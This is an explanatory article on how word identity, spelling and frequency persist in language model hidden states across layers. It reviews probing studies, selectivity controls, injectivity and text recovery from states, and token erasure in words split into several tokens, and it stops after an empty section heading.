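# How word form and word frequency shape the hidden states of language models

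## What hidden states are and what counts as a lexical effect

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Each layer of the network produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for each piece of the text, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. Engineers use them to search document collections, and researchers use them to detect concepts and to explain what a model computes. A hidden state depends on which words the writer chose and how common those words are, although both groups usually treat it as a record of what the text means. A lexical effect is the part of this dependence that goes beyond what the words mean in their context.

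### From a sentence to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get a token of their own and rarer ones are split into several, so "The hedgehog walked home" might become "The", "hedge", "hog", "walked", "home". *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) puts the vocabulary of many models at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of 262,000.

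Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding table, a matrix $E$ with one row per vocabulary token. In many current models, which handle word order by rotating vectors inside the attention step, the token's starting vector is just this row, as *Curved Inference* (2025) sets out. Older models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 add a second vector that depends on the token's position. Neither vector depends on the neighbouring words, so "walked" has the same row whether its subject is a hedgehog or a baseball player.

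The layers then bring in context. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

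$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network. Models that generate text normally use causal attention, in which a position receives information only from itself and from earlier positions. So the hidden state at "walked" can reflect the hedgehog but not the home.

After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the vector (layer normalization, LN) and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$, which again has one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

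$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

At "home" a full stop would probably score well.

### Why the starting vector can survive to the end

Because each layer adds to the stream, the last hidden state of a token $t$ is a plain sum:

$$h_L = E[t] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}\right).$$

The first term depends only on the token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded that information stays in the stream unless a layer removes it. They also described a direct path from the starting vector to the output matrix that bypasses every layer. This path can only encode which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

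Information about the current token can survive in the residual stream, but nothing guarantees that it will. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear information from the stream by writing the negative of what an earlier component wrote. The model is trained to predict the next token at each position, so information about the current token is useful only as far as it helps with that prediction or serves later positions through attention.

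The starting vector also becomes a smaller part of the stream with depth. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream gets longer as layers add to it, so the share of any one contribution shrinks. Suppose the starting vector and each of the 64 updates in a 32-layer model have length 1 and are all perpendicular. The sum then has length $\sqrt{65}$, and the starting vector accounts for 1/65 of its squared length. Anyone who knows the starting vector's direction can still read off its component at full strength. Real updates are neither equal in length nor perpendicular, but the example shows how a signal can be a small share of the stream and still be perfectly readable.

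Some models from 2026 do not use the plain sum. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaced it with a weighted sum, in which each layer sets its own weights over the outputs of earlier layers. The equations in *Depth Memory* (2026) show that the starting vector remains a separate term in this sum, so a deep layer can give it a large weight again. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a variant that groups layer outputs into blocks.

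Other designs feed vectors that depend only on the token into deep layers. In the two smallest Gemma 4 models, each layer has its own small embedding for every token. In *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), attention in the last third of the layers takes its value vectors, the ones it passes between positions, from a table indexed by token, so they contain no context. *Memory Attention* (Kang, 2026) adds a table entry of this kind to a contextual vector. Anyone measuring lexical effects should check for such components first, because they may be the reason deep layers carry a strong trace of the token.

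### Comparing and reading hidden states

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. Some papers instead scale both vectors to length 1 and use the straight-line distance between them. This ranks pairs of vectors in the same order, since the squared distance is then $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$.

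Cosine similarity needs one vector per text, but a model produces one per token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses the two standard ways of getting a single text embedding. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens at some layer $\ell$, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{\ell,t}$. The other method takes the hidden state of the last token, which with causal attention is the only position with access to the whole input (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, 2026). Variants include weighted means and averages over several layers (*LLM-based Embeddings*, 2026). There are also embedding models, which are language models trained further to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.

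Pooling affects how wording enters the comparison. If each hidden state is the plain sum of a starting vector and the layer updates, the mean of the hidden states includes the average of the starting vectors. This average is a bag of words, which records which tokens occur but not their order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same average, so any difference between their mean-pooled embeddings comes from the layer updates. A last-token embedding directly contains only one starting vector, often that of a full stop, and information about the other words has to arrive through attention. Both the wording and the meaning of a text therefore reach it less directly.

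Researchers train a probe to find out whether a vector holds a property, such as past or present tense. They leave the model unchanged, collect hidden states from one layer, label each with the property and fit a small classifier that predicts the label. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the coordinates per label and picks the label with the highest sum. If it does well on new examples, the property is linearly readable at that layer. A probe can also score well by memorizing which word goes with which label. Researchers check for this by measuring selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy it reaches on random labels.

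### The lexical properties

Token identity, meaning which vocabulary entry is at a given position, is the narrowest property researchers study. Spelling and casing are properties of the characters within a token. "Walked" and "walked" are usually separate entries with unrelated row numbers, which don't encode their letters. If hidden states reflect that the two strings differ only in a capital letter, the model has learned this from the contexts in which the tokens appear.

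Words can also be grouped by lexeme (the dictionary word) or by inflection (the grammatical form). *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) gives the example of "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped", where "walked" shares a lexeme with "walk" and an inflection with "jumped". Inflection is only partly a matter of wording, because past tense is part of what a sentence means. A hidden state should therefore reflect tense, and this counts as a lexical effect only when, for instance, two sentences have similar hidden states merely because both contain many verbs ending in "-ed".

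Frequency is how often a word occurs in running text, and its distribution is skewed. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank, so the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words followed the law exactly, the top 100 words would make up about 45% of all text and the rarer half of the vocabulary about 6%. Papadimitriou and Prince give "the" and "of" as examples of common words and "hedgehog" and "popsicle" as examples of rare ones.

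This skew affects training because a row of the input table gets an update only when its token appears in the current batch. The row for "the" changes at practically every step, and the row for a rare token seldom does. Models that use the same table for input and output, as GPT-2 small does according to *VASAE* (2026), are an exception, since every token takes part in the output softmax. The skew also affects measurement. An average over running text mostly describes a few hundred common words and an average over the vocabulary mostly describes rare ones, so the two can differ for the same model.

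Lexical overlap is the share of words that two texts have in common. Unlike everything above, it is a property of a pair of texts. The dog and cat sentences overlap completely but mean different things, so each is a distractor for the other. A distractor is a text that has most of the same words as another text but a different meaning.

Lexical effects are hard to measure because texts that share words usually share meaning too. Two texts that both contain "hedgehog" are probably both about hedgehogs, so their embeddings should be close. High similarity between texts with shared words is therefore no evidence of a lexical effect. The evidence has to come from different words with similar meanings, such as "sofa" and "couch", or from one word with different meanings, such as "bank" for the side of a river and for a financial institution.

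### Present, dominant, consequential

Saying that hidden states "encode" a lexical property can mean any of three things. A probe may be able to recover the property from the hidden states. The property may largely determine the distances between hidden states, so that those sharing it lie close together. Or it may change the result of a task that uses the hidden states, such as which document a search returns.

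Casing makes a simple worked case. Suppose a text embedding consists of a meaning part, a vector of length 10, and one extra coordinate that is $+s$ for a text in capitals and $-s$ for one in lower case. A probe that checks the sign of this coordinate is right every time, whatever the size of $s$. The cosines, however, depend on $s$ a great deal:

| | Same meaning, different casing | Unrelated meaning, same casing |
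|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| $s = 20$ | −0.60 | 0.80 |

With $s = 1$, casing is fully encoded but barely affects the distances. Removing its coordinate would hardly change a search that ranks documents by cosine. With $s = 20$, probe accuracy is exactly the same, but casing affects the distances much more than meaning does.

Even then, the harm depends on the use. If every query and document is in lower case, the large coordinate adds the same amount to every comparison, so the ranking doesn't change. But a program that flags duplicates at any cosine above 0.7 would wrongly flag unrelated texts in the same data, because they now score 0.80. The small coordinate can also cause harm. A classifier for angry messages may learn to rely on casing if all the angry messages in its training data are in capitals, even though casing barely changes the distances.

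Real models have something like the large coordinate. Papadimitriou and Prince chose a rank-based distance partly because earlier work had found oversized dimensions that distort other distance measures but have little causal influence on the model's behaviour. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different inputs lead to different hidden states. If so, the exact wording is always present in principle, and finding that a property is present tells us little. It is more informative to measure how easily a simple probe can read the property, and at which layer, though this still doesn't show how much the property affects distances between states or whether the model uses it.

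### The assumption that depth replaces wording with meaning

Much work with hidden states assumes that early layers represent words and late layers represent meaning. Rizwan and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption behind the wide use of text embeddings from language models. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) also mentions in passing that token-level distinctions in the embedding table are "later abstracted away in deeper layers". If this were right, researchers could avoid lexical effects simply by using a later layer.

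The idea comes largely from studies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns to fill in masked words using context from both sides. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) trained probes for ten properties on each of the 12 layers of BERT's smaller version, using the vector of a special token at the start of the input. They summarized the result as surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) ran eight labelling tasks and found an order like that of older language-processing software, with parts of speech earliest, then phrase structure, then semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

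Neither study shows that meaning replaces wording. Tenney and colleagues tested where grammatical and semantic information becomes available, but not whether information about the word itself fades. Jawahar and colleagues did test for which words a sentence contains. Accuracy fell from a peak of 69.8% in layer 4 to 49.1% in layer 12, which still left a good deal of information about wording in the top layer. Both studies also measure only whether information is present, and Tenney and colleagues cautioned that seeing a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

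The layered picture may also not apply to newer models. Li and Subramani point out that it comes from studies of first-generation models such as BERT and GPT-2. BERT is trained to predict a missing word at the same position, while a text-generating model is trained to predict the next word, so there is no strong reason to expect the two kinds of model to treat the current word alike in their last layers.

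The assumption combines two claims, that meaning becomes easier to read in deeper layers and that wording loses its influence there. The first could be true without the second. A residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of them. This leaves room for later layers to add meaning without overwriting information about the word.

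## Reading the current word back out of each layer

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different inputs lead to different hidden states and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those states. So when a probe fails to find a word, the word is still encoded in the hidden state but has become hard to read, and how hard depends on the layer.

### Why different texts give different states

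Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's hidden state for an input $s$ in a model with parameters $\theta$. The proof takes two different inputs $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

A transformer consists of sums, products, exponentials and similarly smooth operations, so $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve in a plane. A random draw has probability zero of landing in such a set.

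One parameter setting that separates the two inputs is enough to rule out the first case. If the inputs differ in their last token, setting the layers to add nothing leaves two different embeddings. If they differ earlier, one attention head can be set to copy the first differing token to the last position. Developers draw a model's initial parameters from a continuous distribution, so an untrained model separates the two inputs with probability one.

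Training doesn't undo this, because a step of gradient descent is also a real-analytic map, and the proof shows that it cannot concentrate a continuous distribution of parameters on a set of measure zero. Since there are only finitely many inputs up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

The theorem has exceptions, such as a model in which two vocabulary entries have been given identical embeddings. It also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round, so two states could differ by less than the rounding error. The paper therefore includes a search for collisions among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, which form about 5 billion pairs. No pair came within the collision threshold of $10^{-6}$ at any layer of any model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. This doesn't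 make the last layer easier to read, because the vectors get longer with depth. A larger search took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every vocabulary token to each. For the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this gave over 343 billion pairs and no collisions.

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, relies on causal attention. Once the first $t-1$ tokens are known, the state at position $t$ depends only on the token there. SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another, using gradients to choose the next, and keeps the one that reproduces the state. On GPT-2 small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the model's weights and the states at all positions of a layer. The theorem implies that the last token's state alone would be enough to recover the prompt, but the paper leaves an efficient algorithm for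 that case to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a slower method on the last layer of GPT-2. At each position they put a free vector in place of the token's embedding and adjusted it until the model produced the right state. They then tested real tokens close to that vector. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster. Their method failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, and recovered words with more content almost perfectly.

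Both algorithms may run the whole model hundreds of times to recover one word, whereas a search engine that compares embeddings only computes a cosine. Most uses of hidden states therefore depend on how easily a simple operation can read the word.

Injectivity also creates a problem for probing. A state that identifies the text also identifies every property of the text, including labels assigned to its words at random. A powerful enough probe could learn any of these properties, so its accuracy needs a baseline for comparison.

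### Building the probe

To build a token-identity probe, a researcher labels each hidden state with the token at its position, then trains a separate probe for each layer on some of the occurrences and tests it on the rest. The residual stream is the best place to probe. Li and Subramani also probed the outputs of the attention heads, where accuracy for lexemes in the middle layers was roughly 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 in the residual stream.

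The researcher first chooses whether the probe should predict the input token or its lexeme. With the input token as target, the probe must distinguish "walk" from "walked" and often has more than 100,000 classes. With the lexeme as target, the two words belong to the same class. The lexeme target requires a corpus annotated with dictionary forms and a rule for words that the tokenizer splits. Li and Subramani use the state at a word's last piece. A lexeme probe can succeed without connecting the two forms, by learning separately that "walk" belongs to class 17 and that "walked" does too. This can happen when the researcher splits the data by occurrence, because both forms appear in training. A stricter design would keep some forms out of training.

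The second choice is how the probe turns a state into a score for each class. An ordinary linear classifier learns one weight vector per class. With 128,000 tokens and 3,000-dimensional states that makes 384 million weights, and the classifier learns nothing useful about a token that never occurs in its training data. Rizwan and colleagues avoid this by scoring against the model's own embedding table. Their probe first applies an affine map to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

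$$z_{\ell,t} = W_\ell\, h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell.$$

It then compares the result with the embedding $e_v$ of every vocabulary token $v$ by cosine similarity and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(v) = \text{softmax}_v\big(\alpha_\ell \cos(z_{\ell,t}, e_v)\big),$$

where $\alpha_\ell$ is a learned scale. Only $W_\ell$, $b_\ell$ and $\alpha_\ell$ need training, which is about 9 million numbers for 3,000 dimensions, and the probe can name tokens that it never met in training.

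$W_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, and the training loss includes a small penalty, $\lambda \lVert W_\ell - I \rVert_F^2$ with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, for moving away from it. Before the first layer, the hidden state is the token's own embedding, so even the untrained probe is right every time. In deeper layers, the trained probe's accuracy measures how well a single linear map can turn the hidden states back into the original token embeddings. The probe will miss a word that the state encodes in a way such a map can't recover.

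Li and Subramani trained a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, alongside their linear probe. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, the network recognized 86% of lexemes and the linear probe 80%. But the network was also ahead by 13 points on random labels, because it can memorize more. The linear probe can also do better than the network, which has to pass everything through 64 hidden units. In the last layer, the network recognized 57% of lexemes and the linear probe 75%. A gap between two such probes is therefore weak evidence that a layer stores words nonlinearly.

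### Control labels and selectivity

Li and Subramani's linear probe is a ridge regression. Let $X$ be a matrix with one hidden state per row, and let $Y$ have a 1 in each row in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The weights then have a closed form:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

For a new state $x$, the prediction is the class with the largest entry in $xW$.

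For comparison, they use a control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They give every word form a random class, the same one at each occurrence, and train an identical probe on these labels. Random labels have no linguistic content, so the probe can only learn them form by form. Selectivity at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\text{Sel}_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{control}}.$$

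For example, suppose that "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped" are equally frequent and that the hidden state has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ for forms of "walk" and $-1$ for forms of "jump". The second is $+1$ for the base form and $-1$ for the past tense. A linear probe for the lexeme reads the first coordinate and is always right. Now suppose that the random draw puts "walk" and "jumped" in class A and "walked" and "jump" in class B. No straight line separates these classes, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four forms right. Selectivity is therefore $1.00 - 0.75 = 0.25$.

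Adding a third coordinate that is $+1$ for "walk" and "jumped" and $-1$ for the other two leaves the lexeme exactly as readable as before but makes the random labels readable too. Selectivity drops to 0 because the state now separates the individual forms more completely.

The meaning of low selectivity therefore depends on the question. It is a warning if the question is whether a model groups "walk" with "walked". For finding traces of wording, the control accuracy itself is the relevant measure, because a probe can learn random labels for word forms only if the forms are readable. High accuracy on both tasks means a strong trace of the wording.

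### Two studies of the same question

Rizwan and colleagues trained their probes on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, typically using 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens each. They probed pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, as well as embedding models. Token identity was highly readable in the earliest layers and least readable around the middle of the network. Readability then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The low point coincides with the layers whose embeddings most often place a text closer to a distractor than to its paraphrase.

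Li and Subramani tested 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, on annotated text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The English part has 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 11,720 word forms and 7,848 lexemes. According to their summary, lexeme accuracy starts at 0.8 to 1.0 and falls with depth, while selectivity stays close to zero. Their linear probes for inflection, however, score between 0.90 and 0.98 at every reported depth of every English model. The English data has eight inflection classes, such as plural and past, and always guessing the most common one, singular, would score 0.36.

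The two accounts seem to disagree about the word itself, since one describes a dip and a recovery and the other a steady fall. Li and Subramani's results for individual models resolve most of this disagreement. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy for English at five depths, from the start of the network (0%) to the last layer (100%). The "random" rows give the control accuracy, which is lexeme accuracy minus selectivity.

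| Model | Labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | lexeme | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | random | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 2B | lexeme | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| | random | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| OLMo 2 7B | lexeme | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| | random | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
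| Pythia 6.9B | lexeme | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | random | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 small | lexeme | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| | random | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| BERT base | lexeme | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| | random | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 have the same profile that Rizwan and colleagues found, although Llama recovers by only about two points. Pythia, GPT-2 and BERT decline steadily. Li and Subramani's plots hide the dip because they average over groups that mix Pythia with Llama and GPT-2 with Gemma.

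### What accounts for the remaining differences

The choice of target explains little of the difference between the two profiles. A lexeme probe and a token probe could disagree if late layers kept "walk" but lost the distinction between "walk" and "walked". But the random control labels depend on the exact form, and they show the same dip and recovery in the same models. The lexeme is preserved better than the form, though. Between the start and the end of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy falls by 0.12 for the lexeme and by 0.24 for the control labels.

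The type of probe doesn't explain the dip either, since ridge regression and the affine cosine probe are very different methods and both find it in recent models. Outlier dimensions don't consistently occur with the dip, although a few huge coordinates can dominate a cosine before the probe has learned to suppress them. Li and Subramani found activations of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama, and both models have the dip. GPT-2 and Pythia also have outliers in their middle layers, but neither has the dip.

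The remaining explanation is a difference between the models themselves. Those with a dip are newer and were trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia and about 8 billion for GPT-2. Their architectures differ too, so the comparison can't show which change matters. The recovery also depends on language. In Qwen2.5 7B, lexeme accuracy for English rises from 0.77 at mid-depth to 0.81 at three-quarters depth, but it doesn't recover between those depths in the other five languages. The dip and recovery is therefore a finding about recent models processing English, and anyone working with another language would need to measure the profile again.

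Rizwan and colleagues score every token of running text, so common words such as "the" account for much of their accuracy figure. Li and Subramani score only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they report that rare words cause most of the errors. Because the two studies score different words, their absolute accuracies are not comparable. Word frequency could also affect how accuracy changes across layers, if common and rare words become harder to read out at different depths. A study can check this by reporting accuracy separately for several frequency bands.

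The number of classes matters most for selectivity. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so an English lexeme probe has about 32 million weights and an inflection probe about 33,000. When Li and Subramani assign random labels from thousands of lexeme classes, each class contains one or two forms, so the probe can nearly devote a separate weight vector to each form. Random labels from the eight inflection classes are much harder to learn because each class contains well over a thousand unrelated forms. At mid-depth in Llama, control accuracy is 0.65 for lexemes and 0.49 for inflection. Part of the difference between "near-zero" selectivity for lexemes and 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection therefore comes from the design of the tasks. Li and Subramani also note that the number of classes may explain part of the gap.

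"Near zero" is also a loose description of the lexeme results. After the first layers, English selectivity is mostly between 0.1 and 0.18. How high it can get depends on the language, because a lexeme with only one form gives a lexeme probe no advantage over a random label. The following figures are for Qwen2.5 7B at mid-depth:

| Language | Word forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|
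| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.22 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.00 |

In Chinese, lexemes and forms are almost the same thing, so we can't infer anything about the model from a value of zero. From German to Russian, selectivity rises with the number of forms. Turkish doesn't follow this pattern, and its corpus is by far the smallest. Li and Subramani describe Turkish as the language with the sharpest decline, from 0.95 to 0.25. That doesn't match the results of their individual linear probes, which still score between 0.61 and 0.80 in the last layer. Only the nonlinear probes fall to between 0.23 and 0.44.

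### The current word and the next word

A text-generating model has to predict the next word, so its late layers contain traces of both the current word and the next one at each position. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) first separated these traces in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words and translating. They used the same architecture and English text for each task, so differences between the models came from the task.

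Their measure doesn't need a trained probe. They collected 5 million hidden states per layer for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between the token $t$ and the cluster $c$:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}.$$

This value is zero if the cluster gives no information about the token and highest if the cluster determines the token. The same calculation also works for the next token instead of the current one.

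In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. In the masked-word model, information about the current token fell at first and rose again in the top two layers, where the model has to predict the word at that position. Estimates of mutual information from clusters can be unreliable, so Voita and colleagues checked the result by taking 100 words, mixing the states of each with those of ten similar words, and counting how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. These counts changed across layers in nearly the same way as the mutual information estimates.

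The training task explains why a next-word model would lose information about the current word. Voita and colleagues connect this loss with an earlier finding that untrained recurrent networks do better than trained ones at identifying the current word, since training has not yet caused them to discard information. Li and Subramani saw a related effect during the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia, where lexeme accuracy was highest at early checkpoints and then declined, while selectivity rose. Control accuracy must therefore have fallen even faster, so the exact form became harder to read during training.

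Two results are harder to explain. BERT also fills in masked words, but its lexeme accuracy keeps falling up to the last layer. One possible reason is that BERT applies another learned transformation between its last layer and its output scores, so the word may become readable again only after that step. The partial recovery in recent next-word models is also unexplained. Voita and colleagues' six-layer model showed no recovery, and the newer studies probe only for the current word, so they don't show how the recovery relates to the growing information about the next word.

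The distinction matters when comparing texts by the last token's state. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" share hardly any words, but a model should continue both with "Paris". If their late-layer states are close, the shared next word may be the reason, and a probe for the current word would not detect it. Training two probes on the same states, one for the current token and one for the next, solves this problem.

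Even two probes can mislead, because neighbouring words predict each other. If a state strongly predicts "Obama" as the next word, a probe can guess that the current word is "Barack" even if no trace of "Barack" remains. A cleaner test keeps one word fixed and varies the other, for instance by comparing "Barack" before "Obama" with "Barack" before "and".

Some researchers skip the probe and multiply a middle layer's state directly by the output matrix, a method called the logit lens. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2,398 sentence beginnings and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were real words. In GPT-2, which uses one table for input and output, most were real words from the first layer on. In a small Pythia model, which has two separate tables, the early layers gave mostly strings of brackets and punctuation. Buxó-Lugo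 and colleagues attribute this difference to the separate tables.

When a model uses a single table for input and output, the vector that represents "Barack" as the current word also raises the score of "Barack" as the next word. A high score in a middle layer could therefore be a remnant of the input or the start of a prediction. With separate tables, a researcher can compare the hidden state with each one, although an early layer's state may match neither well without a trained map.

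## Words split into several tokens

The probes described so far look for one vocabulary token at one position, but many words have no token of their own. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means north or east. It splits "Hawaii" into two pieces and "hawaii" into four. Anyone who wants the hidden state of such a word has to choose among several positions and needs to know whether the state at the chosen position still depends on how the tokenizer split the word.

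With causal attention, the hidden state at "ort" in "northeastern" can't reflect the later piece "astern", so the last piece is the first position where a model could represent the whole word. Combining the pieces is called detokenization. Most evidence for detokenization comes from hidden states, while most evidence that the pieces continue to matter comes from models' answers.

### Token erasure at the last piece

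In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe predicts the token at position $t+i$ from the hidden state at position $t$, with a separate probe for each layer and each offset $i$ from −3 to 1. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text and tested them on data that included the last tokens of names in 5,063 factual prompts and, for Llama 2, the last tokens of 80,606 split words from Wikipedia.

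At the last token of a split word or a name, the probes' accuracy for that token and the ones before it drops sharply within the first layers. Accuracy does not drop this way at other positions, including the earlier tokens of a name, such as "Star" in "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces while it builds a representation of the whole. The state at the last token still encodes the pieces, but a linear map that recovers them at other positions fails there.

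Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into an erasure score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\,\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} w(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big).$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ is how much the probe's probability for the correct token at $t+i$ falls between layer 1 and layer 9. The weight $w(t,i)$ is $+1$ if that token belongs to the sequence and $-1$ if it comes before it. For example, Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g", "ary". If the probability for "Cal" falls at the two later positions, this raises the score of the full sequence, which includes "Cal", and lowers the score of the fragment "g", "ary", which comes after it.

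The score is more useful as a description than as a way to detect words. Feucht and colleagues used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into high-scoring segments. Of the roughly 1,800 recurring sequences they extracted for Llama 2, 44.9% were split words or names, but these covered under 2% of the split words in the text. For Llama 3, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". A low score therefore doesn't show that a model treats a word only as separate pieces.

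### Reading the whole word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) looked for what replaces the information that erasure makes hard to read at a word's last piece. The study took words that have a single token, such as "cats", forced a split into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", and compared the hidden state at the last piece with every row of the input embedding table. In Llama 2 7B, the closest row was the one for the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and for 93.2% of the words it was the closest in at least one layer.

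Words like "northeastern" have no row to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model express it in words. They instructed the model to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state from the split word's last token in place of the word to repeat. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word, token by token, in up to 64% of cases.

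Kaplan and colleagues summarize both tests by saying that most words become decodable after 3 to 5 layers, and some only after 15. This fits the Patchscopes results better than the embedding comparison, where accuracy was high only from layer 8 onward. One likely reason for the difference is that Patchscopes passes the inserted state through the whole network again, so later layers can finish a partly assembled word.

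For about 23% of the split words, no layer's hidden state produced the correct word. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that these words are missing from the model's inner lexicon, its stock of words beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. But the test also requires the model to spell the word out, so some failures could come from the spelling rather than the hidden state.

Another experiment supports the idea that the model recognizes words and not just familiar token sequences. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 real words, while keeping typical word endings in final position. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last token's state at layer 13. Using the second-to-last token's state, it reached only 61%, although in real words that token also follows the earlier ones in a familiar sequence.

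### How the early layers assemble a word

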